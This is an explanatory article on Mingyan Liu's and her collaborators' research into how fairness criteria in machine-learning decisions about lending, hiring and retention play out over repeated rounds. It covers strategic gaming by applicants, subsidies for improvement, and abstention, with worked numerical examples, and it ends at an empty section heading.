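# Mingyan Liu on fairness, robustness and privacy in machine learning systems that shape their own data

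## Why does Mingyan Liu say fairness cannot be judged from a single decision?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. The field developed around machine learning, in which a computer fits a rule to past data and an institution uses the rule to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a college place. Such a rule can perpetuate past discrimination, so researchers have proposed mathematical criteria that a fair rule should meet. Most of this work applies a rule to one set of applicants and compares the results across groups. Mingyan Liu, an electrical engineer at the University of Michigan, argues that fairness must also be judged over later rounds, because people react to the decisions they get and their reactions become part of the data behind the next decisions. As a result, a rule that meets a fairness criterion today can leave the groups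 further apart later.

Liu has taught at Michigan since 2000 and became its dean of engineering on 15 May 2026. Her official biography, Michigan Engineering's *Dean Mingyan Liu*, lists her expertise as sequential decision and learning theory (how to choose well when choices come one after another), game theory and incentive mechanisms, with a growing emphasis on cybersecurity. In a July 2026 interview with Michigan Engineering, she described her field as networked systems, including the design of incentives that "induce more socially desirable behaviors". She said that AI speeds up drug discovery and takes over hazardous routine work, and that people also use it to "amplify misinformation and bias". The word "bias" is the interview's only reference to fairness. She made her argument about fairness in talks and joint papers several years earlier.

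### A one-time check on a loan rule

Two criteria recur throughout this literature. Write Z for a person's group (a or b), Y for the truth about that person (1 if qualified, for instance if they would repay a loan) and Ŷ for the decision (1 for yes). The vertical bar means "given that". Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires equal acceptance rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = b)

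Equal opportunity requires equal acceptance rates among the people who are qualified:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Z = b)

Both formulas appear in this form in a survey by Xueru Zhang and Mingyan Liu (2020), *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*; Zhang was then a doctoral student at Michigan. Here is how a bank might fare against them, with invented numbers:

| | Group a | Group b |
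|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved | 50 | 50 |
| Approved, would repay | 45 | 30 |
| Approved, would default | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Acceptance rate among those who would repay | 45/60 = 75% | 30/40 = 75% |

The bank meets both criteria exactly. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and refused applicants' scores don't change. Group a's total score rises by 45 × 75 − 5 × 150 = 2,625 points, or about 26 per applicant. Group b's falls by 20 × 150 − 30 × 75 = 750 points, or 7.5 per applicant. One round of lending has widened the gap in average scores by almost 34 points, even though it satisfied both criteria.

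If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, group b would gain 7.5 points per applicant, but every entry in the table would stay the same. Whether the loans help or hurt group b therefore depends on the size of that drop, which the check doesn't measure. Equalized odds, a stricter criterion in the survey, also compares acceptance rates among unqualified applicants. The bank would fail it (5 of 40 against 20 of 60) whether group b's scores rose or fell, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

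### The 2018 result on delayed impact

The figures of 75 and 150 points come from a simulation by Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. Lydia Liu, then at Berkeley, is a different person from Mingyan Liu, and her paper is an earlier source of the same idea. It follows the consequences of a decision for exactly one step. A bank picks a lending rule for each group so as to maximise its profit, either freely or subject to statistical parity or equal opportunity. Let π(x) be the share of a group with credit score x, τ(x) the chance that the bank lends at that score, and Δ(x) the average change in score that a loan then brings about. The group's mean score moves by

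Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

with the sum running over all scores. A positive Δμ is improvement, zero is stagnation and a negative value is decline.

The bank lends first to the applicants with the highest scores. As it lends to a larger share of a group, Δμ rises while the borrowers are safe, levels off, then falls as each further loan goes to someone more likely to default, and eventually drops below zero. A fairness criterion in effect determines where on this curve the bank stops, and Lydia Liu and colleagues proved that either criterion can put a disadvantaged group in any of the three regions. The danger of too much lending is greatest when the group is a small part of the population, because raising the small group's lending rate then costs the bank less than turning away profitable customers in the large one. Equal opportunity can also give the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a bank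 with no constraint would. Neither criterion is better in all settings.

The proof also implies, awkwardly, that a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score. This assumes that any loan worth making for the bank also raises the borrower's expected score. The assumption is somewhat plausible for lending, where a default costs the bank the principal and a repaid loan earns it only the interest, but it needs separate justification in other settings.

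The team's simulation used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with repayment records, to compare Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity and plain profit-seeking did not. When a default cost ten times as much, no policy lowered it. The scores and default rates are real, but the score changes and the bank's payoffs are assumptions, so the simulation shows that the harm can occur with realistic score distributions but not how often it does. The model also assumes that refused applicants' scores do not change on average, and it stops after one round. The team concedes that over longer periods the wider economy might outweigh the effect of lending. The fairness criteria do harm in a narrower range of cases if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged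 group repays, and such underestimation is a common reason for wanting these criteria.

*The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022), a later paper on fairness over time, counts the work of Lydia Liu and colleagues among the earliest technical work of its kind. But they cite related work by others, including a 1992 economic argument for affirmative action by Foster and Vohra and recent models of labour markets and policing.

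### The argument of the 2022 talk

Mingyan Liu extends the analysis from a single decision to a series of decisions. She made her case in an online talk on 8 March 2022, and the abstract is in Bilkent University's *Sequential Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022). She spoke under nearly the same title in California that November, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

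Liu's argument starts from a feedback loop in which an algorithm makes decisions about people and their responses shape the data it uses next. She considers two kinds of response. In the first, people stay or leave depending on how accurate the system seems to them, which changes who is in the data. Her example is speech recognition software. Speakers whose words it often gets wrong stop using it, so the next version has fewer voices like theirs to learn from. In the second, people make an effort that depends on the decision they received, which changes what the people in the data are like. Job applicants, for instance, may or may not improve their qualifications after hearing whether they got an offer.

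Liu then imposes a standard criterion, such as statistical parity or equal opportunity, at every stage, and asks where the system ends up in the long run. She finds that short-term fairness can worsen the long-term gap, in representation where people leave and in qualifications where they make an effort. The abstract does not say how often this happens. She reports that fairness interventions can also misfire when people game the system, changing their observable features to get a better decision without changing the quality those features are meant to measure. She concludes that "fairness cannot be defined outside a larger feedback system".

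That last sentence goes beyond the results. The models show that the effects of a criterion depend on how people respond. Someone who takes fairness to mean treating equally qualified people equally at the moment of decision could accept every theorem and still call the rule fair and its later effects a separate problem. Defining fairness by those effects requires another premise, roughly that a fairness criterion exists to protect the weaker group and fails if that group ends up worse off. Many people would accept this premise. Lydia Liu and colleagues note that the criteria are clearly meant to protect that group, and that rigorous arguments that they do so are often missing. But the premise is a moral one, so it can't be derived from a model of borrowers or job applicants.

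### Which sequential problems the argument covers

Only some series of decisions form this kind of loop. Zhang and Mingyan Liu divide the research by whether decisions alter the underlying population, and they reach different conclusions for the two cases.

Where the population stays the same, the difficulty is learning from partial information. For example, a firm might repeatedly pick one of K candidates and see only how that pick turns out. In work by Joseph and colleagues that the survey covers, a fair firm may favour one candidate over another only if that candidate really is better in expectation. Until the evidence separates them, the firm has to choose at random among all candidates whose estimated ranges overlap, directly or through a chain of others. This slows learning, and the upper bound on the firm's total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly with √(K³T), compared with only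 the logarithm of T for a standard algorithm without the constraint. Zhang and Liu conclude that fairness reduces performance in most problems of this class.

Checking each part for fairness can still mislead about the whole. Blum and colleagues, also in the survey, studied a decision-maker who relies on several predictors, each of which satisfies equal opportunity over the whole period. People in their model do not react to decisions. If they can arrive in any order, including the worst one, no method of choosing among the predictors can both guarantee accuracy close to the best predictor's and preserve equal opportunity.

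Predictive policing fits the scheme less well. Ensign and colleagues modelled a department that sends more officers wherever it has recorded more crime. Those officers then record more crime, which draws more officers, and one district can eventually absorb the entire force even if true crime rates are similar everywhere. In their survey, Zhang and Liu place this among the problems where decisions do not affect the population, and they introduce that class as one where decisions therefore do not affect future data either. But the police records can become skewed without any resident behaving differently, because the police change where they look. The survey's distinction does identify the cases where people change, which are the ones Mingyan Liu's talk is about, but data can become skewed in both kinds of case.

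Findings are mixed in models where decisions do alter the population, such as the delayed-impact model and one by Kannan and colleagues. In Kannan's model, a college admits students based on a noisy entrance exam, and an employer then hires graduates based on their grades. If the two groups differ in average qualification but have the same spread, no exam cut-off lets the employer's hiring both satisfy equal opportunity and ignore group membership. Both goals can be met together in special cases, for instance if the exam is perfectly accurate, or if a very selective college withholds grades from employers. Whether the college's rule is fair therefore depends partly on how employers hire its graduates.

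Hu and Chen found a case where a short-term fairness criterion helps in the long run. In their model of a labour market, statistical parity in temporary jobs eventually brings two groups to the same reputation, whereas applying the same hiring rule to everyone lets their reputations diverge. Anyone who reads Mingyan Liu as arguing that short-term criteria generally backfire has to account for this result.

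Models of shifting qualifications also give mixed results. Statistical parity makes the groups equal under some conditions, but under others it can disrupt an equality that unconstrained decisions would have reached. For models in which users leave, Zhang and Liu's main warning in the survey is that common fairness criteria often equalise something other than what keeps users in the system. They conclude that defining fairness requires a good understanding of why users stay or leave, and they admit that this understanding is usually incomplete in practice. If a sound definition of fairness needs a model of the feedback loop, a bank or an employer without such a model cannot yet define fairness soundly.

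### What the NSF and Amazon project set out to learn

A grant announced in early 2021 funded research on this gap. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave $625,000 and Amazon $375,000 for "Fairness in Machine Learning with Human in the Loop", according to UC Santa Cruz's *Computer scientist Yang Liu wins $1M grant for research on fairness* (2021). Yang Liu led the project from Santa Cruz. Mingyan Liu led the Michigan part, alongside Parinaz Naghizadeh at Ohio State and Ming Yin at Purdue. "There's a lot we need to learn," Mingyan Liu said of the work in the University of Michigan's *Equity and Fairness* (2021), "if we want solutions that achieve equity in the long-term." She attributed much of the bias in current systems to having plenty of data on some groups and little on others.

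The team wanted to know how people in different subgroups react to fair and unfair decisions, and how those reactions alter the data, later decisions and people's welfare after many rounds. They also aimed to use the answers to design better criteria and interventions, according to Purdue University's *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021). They planned to start with mathematical models and then run experiments. The experiments would be a kind of online game in which a participant gets a profile, applies for a loan, hears the decision with some feedback, and can change the profile before trying again. Yang Liu told UC Santa Cruz that he was most excited about the experiments because "typically we don't have good data on how people respond".

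## Can a rule that is fair at every step widen the gap between groups?

A rule that is fair at every step can widen the gap between groups in the mathematical models that Mingyan Liu built with Xueru Zhang and others. Whether this happens outside the models depends on how people respond to decisions, and researchers have done little to measure those responses.

### When errors drive users away

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, modelled a service whose users stay or leave depending on how it treats them. Mingyan Liu is one of the paper's four authors. Write N(t) for the expected number of users from one group in round t, π(t) for the fraction who stay on to the next round, and β for the number of newcomers per round. Then

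N(t+1) = N(t) π(t) + β

In the main version of the model, π falls as the service makes more errors about the group, as in Mingyan Liu's speech recognition example. A group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, which happens at β / (1 − π) users. Suppose that each of two groups gains 50 users a round:

| Users lost per round | Group a settles at | Group b settles at | Group b's share |
|---|---|---|---|
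| a 10%, b 40% | 500 | 125 | 20% |
| a 10%, b 50% | 500 | 100 | 16.7% |
| a 25%, b 25% | 200 | 200 | 50% |

A fairness constraint that raises group b's user losses from 40% to 50% increases representation disparity, the gap between the groups' shares of users. If both groups lose 25% of their users, the disparity disappears, but the service has 400 users instead of 625.

A fairness constraint can raise a group's losses because of how the system chooses its rule. In each round it accepts everyone who scores above a cut-off, and it picks the cut-offs that minimise

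(a's share of users) × (a's error rate) + (b's share of users) × (b's error rate)

Without a fairness constraint, the system can give each group its own best cut-off, and the groups' relative sizes make no difference. Statistical parity or equal opportunity ties the two cut-offs together and forces a compromise. As group a's share grows, the compromise moves towards a's best cut-off and away from b's. Group b then suffers more errors, more of its members leave, and its errors count for even less in the next round. Using one cut-off for everybody also ties the groups together, so ignoring group membership does not avoid the problem.

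Zhang and colleagues proved that under these conditions, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling until the cut-offs settle. The proof assumes the system knows how scores are distributed in each group. In a further simulation, the system had to learn from the users who remained, and the disparity grew more because the shrinking group also supplied fewer examples.

Equal error rates is the criterion that preserves representation in this model, because errors drive people out. To check that the right criterion depends on why users leave, Zhang and colleagues changed the cause of departure. When users left because unqualified people were accepted, which is the one type of error that the paper's version of equal opportunity equalises, equal opportunity did better at keeping the groups in proportion. When qualified and unqualified members each reacted to errors about their own kind,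 none of the four criteria preserved representation.

The main experiment used simulated scores for two groups. One group was easier to classify because the scores of its qualified and unqualified members differed more. In the sample runs, 20,000 newcomers arrived each round, split evenly between the groups or three to one in favor of either. Under every criterion except equal error rates, the easier group ended up with most of the users, even when the other group had more newcomers.

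The paper doesn't report a run without the fairness constraint, but its settings allow a rough estimate of that case if both groups arrive in equal numbers. With the best separate cut-off for each group, the system would misclassify about 7% of the harder group and 1.5% of the easier one, and the harder group would settle at about 17% of users. A single cut-off for both would raise the harder group's error rate to about 12% and lower its share of users to about 11%. So the constraint widens the disparity, but most of the disparity would exist without it.

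Equal error rates would bring the harder group back to half of all users but would not serve it any better. No cut-off can get the harder group's error rate below 7%, so the system has to make more mistakes about the easier group until its rate is also 7%. Compared with separate cut-offs, the harder group gains no users, and the easier group shrinks to about a fifth of its size. This is a poor form of fairness, and better data on the harder group would probably do more good.

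Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on Adult, a public dataset of people's characteristics and incomes, and split the people by sex, race or nationality. The dataset doesn't record departures, so they simulated them with the same equation. They warn in the abstract that some groups may vanish from the data entirely. This is too strong for the main model, where β newcomers arrive every round, so the group can never be smaller than β.

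### When decisions change people's qualifications

In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020), Zhang, Tu and colleagues, again including Mingyan Liu, studied the case where nobody leaves but people become more or less qualified. In each round a lender or employer sees a person's score, accepts or rejects them, and tells them the result. The person then may or may not make some effort, and may be qualified or unqualified in the next round.

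Four transition probabilities per group describe the responses. T₀₁ is the chance that an unqualified person who is accepted becomes qualified, and T₀₀ is the same chance after a rejection. T₁₁ and T₁₀ are the chances that a qualified person stays qualified after acceptance and after rejection. Each number lumps together willingness to make an effort, the cost of the effort and any help from the community. If α is the group's qualification rate (the fraction who are qualified), then

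α(t+1) = g₀ (1 − α(t)) + g₁ α(t)

where g₀ and g₁ are the average chances of being qualified next round for people who are unqualified and qualified now. Both depend on how many people the rule accepts. The rate stops changing when

α = g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀)

In an invented example, acceptance helps people become or stay qualified. Among unqualified people, 60% become qualified after an acceptance and 20% after a rejection. Among qualified people, 90% stay qualified after an acceptance and 70% after a rejection. For simplicity, the rule accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. If that rate is 25%, the group's qualification rate settles at 55%. If it is 50%, the qualification rate settles at 67%. If the acceptance and rejection figures are swapped, so that people slack off after an acceptance and work harder after a rejection, the same increase in acceptance lowers the qualification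 rate from 77% to 67%.

The same fairness constraint can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people respond to decisions. Suppose that qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, as do unqualified people, but the groups respond differently to decisions. An unconstrained lender sets a higher cut-off for the group with fewer qualified people, because a given score is weaker evidence of quality there. Statistical parity and equal opportunity both lower that group's cut-off relative to the other group's. Zhang and colleagues proved that these constraints narrow the gap in qualification rates, or leave it unchanged, if acceptance helps people in both groups. If acceptance reduces their motivation, the constraints widen the gap or leave it unchanged. In both cases, the group that was behind remains behind.

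Biased scores complicate this. In one case, the groups respond identically to decisions, acceptance helps, and unqualified people in group b tend to score lower than unqualified people in group a. If good decisions are profitable enough compared with the cost of bad ones, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Statistical parity may narrow it, or may overshoot and leave group a behind. If the groups have different score distributions but would have become equal without a constraint, imposing either criterion makes them unequal.

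The paper's credit experiment started from real FICO credit scores for white and African American borrowers and simulated what happened afterwards, assuming that acceptance helps borrowers. Statistical parity generally brought the groups closer together than equal opportunity did. When qualified borrowers who were rejected were unlikely to stay qualified, equal opportunity widened the gap as T₀₁ rose, even though a higher T₀₁ means that acceptance helps more. The gap also grew when the simulation gave African American borrowers lower transition probabilities than white borrowers.

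The recidivism experiment used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Here "acceptance" means jail and the "qualification rate" is the reoffending rate. The team varied the cut-off for jail under 125 sets of assumptions about how people respond to the decision. If jail reduced reoffending, a stricter policy lowered the long-run rate in every run that settled. If jail increased reoffending, a more lenient policy lowered it in 99% of the runs that settled. Where jail reduced reoffending, the rate kept swinging back and forth in 29% of cases under the standard cut-off. The effect of a stricter or more lenient policy therefore depended heavily on the assumed response. The experiment applied no fairness constraint, so it doesn't test fairness criteria.

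The obvious objection to both papers is that they assume the responses their results depend on. The scores in the experiments are often real, but the departures and changes in qualification are all simulated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the 2019 paper leaves measuring real departures to future work. The theorems still refute the idea that a fair rule must have fair long-run effects. But a particular bank can't use them to predict whether its own rule will widen or narrow the gap, because that depends on numbers it doesn't have.

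### Learning the responses while making decisions

The decision-maker could instead learn how people respond as it goes along. In 2023, Tongxin Yin of Michigan and co-authors Raab, Mingyan Liu and Yang Liu treated long-term fairness as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a program improves by trial and error, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*. The program is designed to make as few serious errors as possible over many rounds while keeping total unfairness below a limit. It can accept worse results now if they lead to a better-qualified population later. It can also aim directly at equal qualification rates, which a one-round rule cannot do because today's decision doesn't change who is qualified today.

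The team's main algorithm, L-UCBFair, estimates how each choice of cut-offs will affect future errors and future unfairness. To encourage exploration, it gives a bonus to choices it has little data on, and it penalizes unfairness more heavily when it misses its fairness target. Yin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the total shortfall in both accuracy and fairness grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, where an episode is a fixed number of rounds. Running four times as many episodes therefore halves the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per episode.

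The guarantee assumes that the population's behaviour has a particular linear structure, that the program can observe everyone's true qualifications, and that each episode begins with a fresh starting population. In the experiments, the team used a neural network, trained beforehand, to find features that roughly fit the linear structure. Restarting the population is easy in a simulation, but a bank can't do it. The second algorithm, R-TD3, drops the linear assumption and gives more weight to fairness as an episode goes on, but it has no guarantee.

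In simulations with scores based on the Adult dataset, the team ran both learning algorithms from 16 starting points for 150 rounds each. Rules based only on the current round, including one with a penalty for violating statistical parity, drove the groups' qualification rates apart. Both learning algorithms raised qualification rates in both groups and made fewer serious errors over time. In another test, with synthetic people, the team made higher acceptance rates lead to lower qualification rates, so a rule based only on the current round was bound to do badly. These results establish what the team set out to show, that a program can learn to give up short-term gains when doing so improves long-term results.

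Yin and colleagues concede that nobody can truly validate the approach without trying it on real populations, which may be impractical and unethical. A survey of the field, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), states that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and is often unsuitable for real-world use. Lending has a further difficulty, because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows analytically that simple long-term methods don't guarantee fairness when the decision-maker sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. L-UCBFair doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the program sees everyone's qualifications.

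### What people did in a lending game

The project funded by the NSF and Amazon planned to collect the missing data with an online loan game. Ming Yin, its co-leader at Purdue, published a study with a very similar design. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects’ Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 809 people to play small-business owners applying for loans from a bank that used an AI system. Each player got a random credit score and a random group, red or blue. Applying cost 50 coins, and an approved loan paid 100. Players could stop after any round and play at most ten, and they kept their remaining coins as real money.

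The game had two versions. In one, the bank approved 70% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their group. In the other, it approved 90% of high scorers and 40% of low scorers in the red group, but only 50% and 20% in the blue group. Each round, players also saw how the bank had treated both groups.

Unequal treatment as such had no detectable effect on how long people stayed, but it mattered whether it hurt or helped them. Blue players facing the biased bank applied for about 0.7 fewer rounds than players facing the fair one (p = 0.023). The favoured red players applied for about 0.6 more, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.075). In a second experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin held the players' own chances fixed and varied only the other group's. Whether players stayed depended mainly on their own chances, while their opinions of the bank's fairness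 also depended on how it treated the other group.

This fits the departure model's basic assumption that people leave because of how the system treats them, but it fits the accuracy version less well. The fair bank made the right decision 70% of the time for both high and low scorers, so players who cared only about accuracy should have stayed equally long. But with that bank, players stayed 0.23 rounds longer for each step up the 12-step credit scale, because they wanted approvals. If real borrowers behave this way, the criterion that matches their reason for leaving is closer to statistical parity, which widens the gap in the accuracy version of the model.

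The game's payments probably explain much of this. With a fee of 50 and a reward of 100, players made money on average by applying only if their chance of approval was above 50%. Applying for a loan takes time and sometimes costs money, so the set-up is reasonable for lending, but it does little to explain why someone gives up on speech recognition software.

The study also had no feedback loop. The bank's system never learned from who stayed, and no decision made a player a better or worse borrower. The transition probabilities in the 2020 model are therefore still unmeasured, and even the direction of the effect isn't obvious. People who see that a system is biased against them might stop trying, or they might try harder because a better profile is their only way to improve their odds.

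### Independent work and the role of chance

Other researchers have taken up the idea that fairness in each round can fail in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) calls it a central finding of the field and cites both papers by Zhang and colleagues for it. It also describes a more hopeful result. Several common fairness criteria usually can't all hold at once, but Somerstep and colleagues showed in 2024 that this conflict can disappear when decisions change the population.

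Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, asked whether a gap can appear between groups that are identical in every way. In their model, a college has places for a fixed fraction of the population, less than half. It admits "high-type" people first, and it admits people of the same type at the same rate in both groups. People who attend have a high chance p of being high-type in the next generation, while high-type people who don't attend have a much lower chance and low-type people who don't attend have none.

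On average, the groups always end up equal. If the college has room for 30% of people and p is 0.9, both groups settle at 27% high-type. But individual outcomes depend on luck, which keeps pushing the groups apart after they reach parity. These gaps are tiny in large populations but can be huge in small ones. With room for 10% and about ten people in each group, the largest gap over 100 generations was close to the maximum possible, and nearly all the high-type people were in one group. With about 100 people in each group, the largest gap was still about half the maximum. Pokharel and colleagues suggest that this matters more for promotions or prestigious fellowships, where few people compete, than for university admissions.

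The gaps close slowly when the programme is very effective. Each generation, the average gap falls to at most p times its previous size, so it takes up to seven generations to halve when p is 0.9. The bound rises to 69 generations when p is 0.99, because a group that is ahead then almost never loses its lead.

Pokharel and colleagues then gave people who missed out on college a slightly higher chance of becoming high-type anyway if their group was ahead. This advantage could arise, for instance, because members of that group help each other find work. Any such advantage makes the gap permanent. With room for 30%, p at 0.9 and no other way for rejected people to be high-type, an advantage of 15 percentage points is enough to shut the other group out of college completely. In a more realistic simulation with continuous ability scores, a small advantage gave the leading group about 60% of the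 places.

This result supports Mingyan Liu's argument that a one-time check is not enough, and it holds even if the groups start out the same. It does not support the stronger claim that fairness criteria themselves cause the harm, because the college's rule is fair in every generation and the lasting gap comes from what happens to the people it turns away.

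## What changes when people adapt to the rule on purpose?

In the model of changing qualifications, people responded to a decision in one way or another with fixed probabilities. In strategic classification, they choose how to respond. They know the rule and can change their features to get a better decision, though doing so takes effort or money. The decision maker first commits to a rule, and people then do whatever leaves them best off under it. A decision maker who foresees this can allow for it when choosing the rule. Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game.

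An applicant who falls short of the cut-off can do nothing, game the rule by changing only the observable features, or improve, which raises true quality as well. The applicant's payoff is the value of acceptance, if accepted, minus the effort spent. Suppose acceptance is worth 10 units, gaming takes 4 units of effort, improving takes 6, and either is enough to pass. The payoff is then 0 for doing nothing, 6 for gaming and 4 for improving, so the applicant games. The decision maker typically gains from accepting a qualified person, loses from accepting an unqualified one and gets nothing from a rejection. It would much prefer the applicant to improve, but it sees the same features either way. A rule is robust to gaming if its decisions stay accurate when people respond like this.

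### When a fairness constraint encourages gaming

Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, studied how gaming and fairness constraints affect each other. Mingyan Liu is one of the five authors. Nobody can improve in their model. Gaming means imitating qualified people, for instance by paying someone else to sit an exam, and the result is a random draw from the scores of the qualified. Qualified people gain nothing from this, so only unqualified people do it. Write F₀(θ) and F₁(θ) for the shares of unqualified and qualified people in a group who score below the cut-off θ. Gaming raises an unqualified person's chance of acceptance by

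B(θ) = F₀(θ) − F₁(θ)

If acceptance is worth 1, people game when their own cost is no more than B(θ). The incentive to game peaks at one cut-off and falls on both sides of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of qualified people and 30% of unqualified people pass at a moderate cut-off. Gaming then adds 50 percentage points to an unqualified person's chance of passing. It adds only 9 points both at a very low cut-off, where 99% and 90% pass, and at a very high one, where 10% and 1% pass.

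A decision maker who foresees gaming therefore moves the cut-off away from the peak. The cut-off goes down if accepting everyone in the group would be profitable, and up if it would lose money. Zhang and colleagues proved that gaming falls in both cases. But if the already disadvantaged group is unprofitable as a whole and the other group is profitable, the decision maker raises the cut-off for the disadvantaged group and lowers it for the other. This widens the gap between them, whether it is measured by statistical parity or equal opportunity.

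The team simulated this with real FICO credit scores and assumptions about how hard gaming is. Among qualified borrowers, the gap in acceptance rates between white and African American borrowers grew from 14 percentage points to 36 when the lender anticipated gaming, and to 56 when gaming was easier for African American borrowers. Qualified people never game in this model, so the whole increase comes from the lender's new cut-offs. The gap can instead narrow or even reverse when both groups are unprofitable as a whole and the better-placed group can game easily enough, because the lender then raises that group's cut-off sharply.

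Adding a fairness constraint usually raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's, and its effect on gaming depends on where gaming peaks. For example, a large, highly qualified group may have a low cut-off and a small, less qualified group a high one. The constraint raises the large group's cut-off slightly towards its peak, so gaming there rises a little. It lowers the small group's cut-off much more. If that cut-off ends up well below the peak, gaming in the small group falls, because most of its members now pass without gaming. If it stops near the peak, gaming rises in both groups. A constraint can also discourage gaming in both groups. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in some cases where both groups are profitable or both are unprofitable, and the group that makes up most of the population is close to break-even. Statistical parity can also discourage gaming in both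 groups in some cases where one group is profitable and the other is not.

In the credit simulations, fairness constraints generally encouraged gaming in one group and discouraged it in the other, but when gaming was very costly, statistical parity encouraged it among both African American and Hispanic borrowers. A lender who ignored gaming could earn more from both groups with a fairness constraint than without one, because its unconstrained cut-offs were already wrong. The gains were small, for example from 0.396 to 0.397 for white borrowers and from 0.181 to 0.201 for Asian borrowers.

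Mingyan Liu said in her 2022 talk that fairness interventions can misfire when people game the system. That fits these theorems if she meant that it sometimes happens, because they also include cases where the intervention reduces gaming. The team had no real data on how burdensome gaming is for applicants.

### Paying people to improve

*Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, again including Mingyan Liu, 2022) models people who can improve as well as game the decision rule. It proves that if, for every kind of improvement, some easier mix of gaming has the same effect on the observable features, no decision rule can get people to improve. The proposed remedy is a discount on improvement, such as cheaper tutoring for an admissions test.

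In the example above, a subsidy of 3 cuts the applicant's cost of improving from 6 to 3. Improving now leaves the applicant with 7, compared with 6 for gaming, so the applicant improves and ends up 1 better off. Any subsidy above 2 would work, because unsubsidized improvement costs 2 more than gaming. The decision maker pays 3 to accept a qualified person instead of an unqualified one, and gains if the switch is worth more than 3 to it.

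A decision maker who chooses to offer the discount should not lose by it, and people can ignore the offer. Finding the best discount is computationally intractable in general, but Jin and colleagues give fast methods for some cases. One such case is when the chance of being qualified rises more and more steeply up to the cut-off, as it roughly does at low credit scores. In that case, the decision maker does best to subsidise people close to the cut-off and let those further away keep gaming.

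The benefits can be unequal. If two groups start with the same skills but one finds it harder to improve, a self-interested decision maker chooses a subsidy that widens the gap in how much the groups improve, because people who find it easier need a smaller subsidy. The other group may be no worse off than before but still fall further behind. Whether this is unfair depends on whether fairness is about the size of the gap or about how the weaker group fares.

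Jin and colleagues also considered a third party, such as a government, that pays the subsidies and charges the decision maker for its more accurate decisions. If the third party wants as many qualified people as possible, it favors the group that is cheaper to subsidize, and the gaps are widest. If it wants fairness, it can spend the surplus from that group on the other one. In simulations with credit scores, the scheme aimed at fairness sharply reduced the gaps or removed them, and produced more improvement than the self-interested lender's scheme. Closing every gap is easiest when the disadvantaged group is a small minority, because the surplus is then spread over fewer people.

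*Incentive Mechanisms in Strategic Learning*, a workshop abstract of the same research by Jin, Zhang and colleagues, presents such incentives as a way to improve "algorithm robustness". The incentives leave fewer people with a reason to fool the rule, though they don't make it harder to fool. This works only if the subsidy goes toward real effort. A college can discount a tutoring course, but it is less clear how a lender would discount financial prudence. If the designer can't lower the cost of particular actions and has to pay bonuses for good features instead, the design problem becomes computationally intractable.

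### Declining to decide

A decision maker might also deter gaming by refusing to decide close cases. In *When In Doubt, Abstain*, Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025) modelled a decision maker who keeps an existing rule but may abstain, for instance by sending the case to a human reviewer. The decision maker loses 1 for a wrong decision and c for an abstention. People can game the rule but not improve, and they benefit only from a definite yes. The first theorem is that the option to abstain never hurts a decision maker who uses it optimally, since they can choose never to abstain. Another is that, if the rule ranks people correctly, a decision maker who expects gaming should abstain at least as much as one who doesn't.

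In their worked example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and everyone above zero is qualified. People will inflate their scores by up to 1 point, and c is 0.3. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 inflates their score to zero. The decision maker wrongly accepts a quarter of the population, an average loss of 0.25 per person. Its best policy is to abstain on scores between −1 and 1. Unqualified people would then have to reach 1, which is too far, so they stop inflating their scores, and the loss falls to 0.075.

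This harms the half of qualified people who score between 0 and 1, because they now have to inflate their scores to 1 to get the acceptance they used to get without effort. Under the paper's cost function, doing so uses up a third of the value of acceptance on average. The decision maker's loss doesn't include this harm, which would fall disproportionately on a group with many members just above the cut-off.

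Abstention can also increase the amount of gaming. If people are willing to inflate their scores by up to 3 points, abstention halves the number of unqualified people who game, but the rest have to inflate their scores so much more that total inflation by unqualified people rises by a quarter. In simulations with 100,000 people per setting, abstention reduced the harm from gaming most when gaming was moderately difficult. It made almost no difference when gaming was very easy or prohibitively difficult.

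### What repeated decisions add

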